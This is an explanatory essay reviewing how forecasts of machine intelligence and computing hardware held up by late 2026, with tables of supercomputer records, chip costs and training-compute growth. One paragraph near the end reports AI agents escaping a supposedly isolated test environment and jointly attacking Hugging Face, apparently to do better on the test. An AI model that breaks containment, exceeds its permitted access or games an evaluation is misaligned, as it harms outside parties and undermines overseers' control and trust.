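Alexander considered the choice of anchor less important. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responded with the example of an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent, but whose range includes a collapse of output caused by the Second Coming and an enormous boom caused by friendly aliens. The extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

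The same post distinguishes this estimate from ordinary rough estimates. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by about a factor of two, some will be too high and others too low, so the result will typically be off by less than a factor of five. This doesn't work if one of the guesses could be off by a factor of a billion.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it gave a range for the computing required but used single values for important trends, such as the rate at which methods improve. A range of rates that included threefold improvement each year would have given early dates a much higher probability.

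The retrospectives also disagree about whether AI has undergone the kind of change that Yudkowsky said would make such forecasts useless. From 2024, developers got much better results by letting models reason longer before answering, which uses more computing when a model runs. The post that criticizes Alexander quotes the chatbot Claude's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, in which GPT-5 took about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That is only 2.5 times as many as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as many as the one before. The post's author considers this change exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because Cotra relied on training compute to predict progress.

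Alexander thought the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. One reader of the critical post agreed, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people and so can't replace growth in training for long. Either way, the change weakens a forecast that counts only training compute. If a model can make up for less training by reasoning longer, there is no single amount of training compute at which transformative AI becomes possible.

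### What forecasters use now

The AI Futures Project compared the available forecasting methods in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Asking experts gave very inconsistent results. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gave a more definite answer. The leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this method some weight but admitted there was something silly about it, since every earlier technology boom had leveled off.

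It was less critical of biological comparisons than Yudkowsky was, and said that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had done surprisingly well compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. But it no longer used the brain to estimate how much computing AI needs, because what AI systems do could now be measured.

Its preferred measurement was METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. (Cotra's horizon was a related but different quantity, a property of training.) The simplest forecast extends this trend to the length of task at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Suppose the horizon is now eight hours and replacing programmers requires a horizon of 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. The horizon would have to double seven more times, which would take 28 months if it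 doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven.

This is the same formula that Moravec and Bostrom used, with hours of work in place of operations per second. Its advantage is that researchers can test whether AI systems complete longer tasks, whereas they learned little about what GPT-4 could do from passing the lifetime anchor. But the forecaster still has to guess what horizon is necessary, and Yudkowsky's objection about the missing threshold applies to that guess. If the necessary horizon is ten times as long as the guess, then with a doubling time of four months the date moves 13 months later.

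Computing still matters in this approach. The AI Futures Project's model relates the time horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so the horizon grows more slowly if companies run short of chips, electricity, money or researchers, and faster as AI automates more of the research. Each doubling of the horizon can also be easier than the last, since a system that could beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. In most of the model's simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress toward human-level AI.

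Slower growth in computing can substantially delay the predicted arrival of transformative AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project checked its April 2025 scenario and found that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of training compute and staff moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

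Better data have not made these forecasts precise. Between April and December 2025, changes to the group's model moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Most of the shift came from modeling AI's contribution to research differently, not from new evidence. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 10 percent chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085.

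By August 2026, the group had added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need, as it explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One uses how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and the other uses AI companies' revenue. The group makes a separate forecast with each method and combines the forecasts in a weighted mixture, much as Cotra combined her anchors. Forecasters can measure all of these quantities again as new systems appear, unlike the computing done by ancient nematodes.

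## How have the forecasts held up by the end of 2026?

Most of the forecasters' dates for hardware were about right, but all of their dates for machine intelligence that have passed were wrong. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left.

### The fastest machines

TOP500, a project that has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, scores each machine on Linpack, a test of how fast it solves a huge set of linear equations. These were the first machines to pass each power of ten from Moravec's estimate of the brain upward:

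| Operations per second | Machine | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | BlueGene/L | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | K computer | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | Summit | June 2018 | 1.22 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | Frontier | May 2022 | 1.10 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

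The K computer was Japanese, and the other four were American. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) gives the K computer's score, and TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives Frontier's.

Bostrom had expected the best supercomputers to reach 10<sup>14</sup> ops between 2004 and 2008 and 10<sup>17</sup> between 2015 and 2024, and they reached both speeds within those periods. Summit was about 115,000 times as fast as the leading machine of June 1997, a doubling every fifteen months, which is halfway between the twelve and eighteen months he had allowed for. Extrapolating the trend was more accurate than relying on the industry's own plans. In August 2000, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene would exceed 10<sup>15</sup> ops and should be ready around 2005. The machine had about a quarter of that power in October 2005, and no computer passed 10<sup>15</sup> until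 2008.

Growth has since slowed. The record speed doubled about every 13 months between 1997 and 2011, then about every 19 months until 2022. China's LineShine, which took first place in June 2026, is only twice as fast as Frontier was four years earlier. In November, TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and reported no changes in the top ten. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the 500 machines together gained 4.4 percent in six months. At that rate, their combined power would take about eight years to double.

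According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, TOP500 thinks computing power on its list is growing more slowly because large cloud companies are buying so many components for AI data centers that other buyers struggle to get them, not because technology has slowed down. Five of the cloud companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A forecaster who followed only the supercomputer rankings, as Bostrom did in 1998, would now miss most of the growth in computing power.

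The AI machines are far more powerful than any of the forecasters thought a mind would need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in March 2025. That is 2,000 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain and ten times what he later calculated for a detailed simulation of every neuron. But TOP500 counts a different kind of operation.

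### What counts as an operation?

Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen digits. Neural networks work well with much less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a chip can process more of those each second. Frontier scored 1.10 × 10<sup>18</sup> on Linpack and 6.86 × 10<sup>18</sup>, about six times as much, on a version of the test that allows mixed precision. LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, scored only 3.6 times as much on the mixed-precision version as on Linpack.

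Pilz and colleagues count 16-bit operations and use the manufacturer's theoretical maximum instead of a test result. By that measure, Summit could perform almost 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, about thirty times its Linpack score.

The forecasters used different units. Moravec counted the instructions of an ordinary computer, and Bostrom treated each bit in a neural signal as one operation. If each 64-bit operation counts as 64 of Bostrom's, the supercomputer Jaguar passed 10<sup>17</sup> in November 2009, six years before his earliest date. But his starting machine of 1997 would also have been 64 times as powerful. These six doublings move his forecast from 2015–2024 to 2009–2015, and Jaguar also falls within that range. His trend therefore holds in either unit, as long as he uses the same unit for both machines. The date when hardware matched the brain still depends on the unit,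 and the trend is not evidence for either one.

### What a thousand dollars buys

Moravec and Kurzweil were more interested in what an ordinary buyer could afford. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second. This unit multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles, so dividing by the number of bits gives the ordinary speed. For $1,000, the results are:

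| Bits per number | Operations per second | Multiple of Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> | Fraction of Kurzweil's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.4 | 1/460 |
| 16 | 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.9 | 1/230 |
| 8 | 1.75 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.75 | 1/110 |

The 32-bit row is probably too generous, because chip makers design AI chips for lower-precision formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses 32-bit numbers throughout so that old and new chips can be compared.

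Moravec expected $1,000 computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s. On these figures, he was right for 8-bit numbers and very close for 16-bit ones. Adjusting for inflation puts the 16-bit figure above his target too, since $1,000 was worth about twice as much when he wrote. However, data center chips aren't sold in $1,000 portions. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI's prices leave out the rest of the computer. The figures are also theoretical maximums, which real programs seldom reach. Moravec's forecast has come true for large buyers of AI chips, but not clearly for the home computers he had in mind.

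Kurzweil's forecast failed. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by about 2023, but at the end of 2025 it bought about a hundredth of that or less. Even his lower estimate of the brain's capacity, 10<sup>16</sup> in 2005, is 57 to 114 times what $1,000 bought. His dates had already assumed chips specialized for neural networks, so the arrival of such chips doesn't excuse the gap.

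He wrongly expected the growth itself to speed up. By his formula, the doubling time should have shrunk to about eleven months by 2025. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy his 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> between 2037 and 2039. Improvement has also been uneven, with performance per dollar growing only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

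Individual chips have also improved more slowly than the forecasters expected. Pilz and colleagues cite gains of 28 percent a year in 32-bit speed and 38 percent in 16-bit speed, or doubling times of 2.8 and 2.2 years. Moravec had put the doubling time for computing power per dollar at twelve months in the late 1990s. Some of the progress since then has come from larger, more expensive chips. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as powerful as its P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so each dollar buys 37 times as much computing power.

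| Hardware forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10<sup>13</sup> ops for $10 million | Before 2010 | Very probably met |
| Moravec, 1988: 10<sup>13</sup> ops for $1,000 | By 2030 | Met by 2025, counting only the chip |
| Moravec, 1998: largest supercomputers pass 10<sup>14</sup> | By about 2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10<sup>14</sup> ops for $1,000 | 2020s | Met or nearly met by 2025, counting only the chip |
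| Bostrom, 1998: best supercomputer at 10<sup>14</sup> | 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: leading AI researchers have 10<sup>14</sup> | Up to ten years later | Met by 2016 |
| Bostrom, 1998: best supercomputer at 10<sup>17</sup> | 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: supercomputer at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | By 2010 | Three years late |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of 100 or more |

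Two of these verdicts are inferences. TOP500 doesn't list prices, but a hundredth of Roadrunner would have performed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second in 2008, and would have cost more than $10 million only if the whole machine had cost over $1 billion. Training Google's 2016 translation system took 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which would have taken more than two years at 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so Google's researchers must have had considerably more computing power than that.

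### The growth of training compute

Moravec and Kurzweil measured progress by how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy, but AI companies have been spending more. According to Epoch AI, this is the main reason the computing used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations to train their image network in 2012. OpenAI used 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3 in 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, about a billion times as many as the 2012 network.

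Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that since 2020 the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, of which higher spending accounts for 1.8, or nearly 80 percent. The rest comes from getting more computing for each dollar. Pilz and colleagues cite lower estimates of 4.2-fold growth in compute and 2.4-fold growth in cost, which would put spending's share at about 60 percent.

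Epoch AI has also split the growth into physical parts, and Pilz and colleagues made a similar breakdown for the ten most powerful AI supercomputers:

| Annual growth | Training runs (Epoch AI) | AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.6× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.6× |
| Length of training | 1.53× | 1.4× |
| Product of the three | 3.6× | 3.6× |
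| Measured growth in training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× |

Multiplying the factors in each breakdown gives less than the measured growth, for different reasons. Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Pilz and colleagues include government machines, which grew more slowly than company ones. When they count only company machines and rate each chip at its fastest number format, computing speed grows threefold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in training time gives the full 4.2. The two breakdowns share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

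Only the increase in each chip's speed resembles the trend that the forecasters extrapolated. It accounts for 27 percent of the growth in training compute in Epoch AI's breakdown and 37 percent in the other. The rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. If developers had never spent more on a training run than OpenAI spent on GPT-3, and the computing a dollar buys doubled every 1.7 years, they could not have afforded a run as large as Grok 4's until about 2038, thirteen years after the actual run.

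Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019, cost about $200 million and drew 13 megawatts. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American homes. Over that period, companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40 to 80 percent. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift may be larger.

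Pilz and colleagues contrast the 2.5-fold annual growth of AI supercomputers with a figure of 1.45-fold for the fastest machine in the TOP500 rankings. This exaggerates the difference, because TOP500's scores for 1993 and 2022 imply growth of about 1.8-fold a year.

None of the 1990s forecasts relied on spending like this. Moravec had told a commenter that almost nobody would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a crash program. Bostrom expected funding to rise steeply, but only once AI had reached the human level and every improvement had become much more valuable. Instead, companies started to spend heavily on systems well short of that level. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

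Spending can't grow at this rate indefinitely. If the trends continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 to cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think electricity is the most likely limit. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Forecasters who extend the recent pace of AI into the 2030s are therefore assuming that spending will keep growing.

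### The forecasts of intelligence

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years, or by 2023 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: AI at the human level | Around 2020 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1998: machines match every human ability | About 2048 | Open |
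| Bostrom, 1998: neuroscientists know enough to imitate the brain | By 2012 | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998: the case for superhuman AI | By 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: an AI improves itself into superintelligence | 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: an AI that can pass as human | By 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Until somebody builds a superhuman machine, every forecast that one would exist by now is wrong, whatever method the forecaster used. The misses show that the most hopeful dates were too early, but not that the dates still to come are too early. Bostrom's miss in 2012 is more informative, because his argument depended on neuroscience and AI then advanced without relying on it.

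If superhuman AI arrives before 2030, Vinge's defenders could argue that the "technological means" existed by 2023, as he predicted, but people had not yet worked out how to use them. This argument would be hard to disprove, which is another reason to judge him by the fixed window.

### What AI could do in late 2026

Intelligence has no equivalent of Linpack. The closest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. But the index compares AI systems with each other, and no score on it marks the point where a system becomes superhuman.

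Some individual achievements would have impressed any of the forecasters. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Anthropic reported that its models had written more than 80 percent of the code it adopted in May.

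Writing code is only part of research, so AI can write most of the code while doing a smaller share of the research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80 percent of it without taking any of that time, the research takes 60 percent as long and so goes about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the survey of technical workers that Cunningham and colleagues cited, and much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic also has an interest in making its products appear capable.

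The same systems can behave badly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. They worked together to attack Hugging Face, a public repository of AI software, apparently to do better on the test. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps outside evaluators would consider problematic. The attack took considerable technical skill, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires general wisdom and social skills.

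No system met that definition at the end of 2026. Solving one great problem is not enough to meet it, since Deep Blue already played chess better than any person in 1997. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to drive progress, but people still ran the AI companies and decided what their systems should work on. In some ways, AI development in 2026 looked more like intelligence amplification, since a programmer directing several AI agents is much like the human-computer teams Vinge had proposed.

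Forecasters disagree about whether the remaining four years are enough. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, adjusted for the slower pace of real events, puts the rapid takeoff just inside Vinge's window. Yet Eli Lifland, of the same group, gave only a 50 percent chance that even coding would be fully automated by mid-2032. Altman thought in 2025 that the takeoff had already started, whereas Quiggin wrote in late 2026 that the singularity had been postponed. Some of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means, but even for a single, fairly well-defined event, Lifland's range spans more than half a century.

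### Vinge's own warning signs

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong, and those predictions are easier to check. In 1993 he expected hardware growth to level off in the early 2000s if machine intelligence was not coming, but growth continued. In his 2007 scenario, customers stopped buying faster machines, but the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year in 2026, down from about sixfold in 2023.

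Vinge's most specific test, from 1998, was whether programmers would move from specifying every part of a program to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. They did so when they began to train neural networks. Vinge was too early in expecting people to describe the resulting systems in biological terms within ten or fifteen years, but he correctly identified the important change in method.

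These results count against some of the ways the singularity might have failed to happen. A shortage of electricity or money could still prevent it, and so could methods that stop improving before they reach human level.

### Would one success vindicate the method?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that Vinge was right to rely on hardware, as many people will if superhuman AI arrives by 2030. The paper uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those 95 to a single year and compared experts' forecasts with everyone else's.

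The experts disagreed widely. As a group, their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older forecasts that had already failed. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, the most popular range. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results, because experts generally do best at tasks that give them quick and frequent feedback, and predicting the first human-level AI gives them none.

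Armstrong and Sotala could measure only how much the forecasters agreed, since AI had not yet arrived. Reducing each range to a single year also discarded some of what careful forecasters meant. For decades, a popular guess has been that AI is 15 to 25 years away. Whenever it arrives, people who guessed this about twenty years earlier will seem to have had foresight, even if they had no method. Vinge's window, 12 to 37 years after he wrote, covers that entire range.

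A single correct forecast may give only modest support to the method behind it. Suppose that a forecaster who trusts hardware trends gives superhuman AI a 60 percent chance by 2030, and one who ignores them gives it 20 percent. If it arrives by then, the odds in favor of the first forecaster's method triple. If it doesn't, they halve. Someone who began undecided would end up at three to one for the method or two to one against it, neither of which is close to certainty. This calculation can't be done for Vinge's forecast because he never stated a probability.

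The hardware forecasts are better evidence that hardware trends can be extrapolated, because people could check them several times. But they were not independent tests, since Moravec and Bostrom were extending much the same curve. They also tested only the claim that computers would keep improving. Vinge's forecast also depended on better computers leading to machine minds. The systems that now make this look plausible used far more computing power than falling prices alone would have provided by 2026. If one of their successors becomes superhuman in 2029, Vinge's date will have been right partly because of corporate spending he had not counted on.
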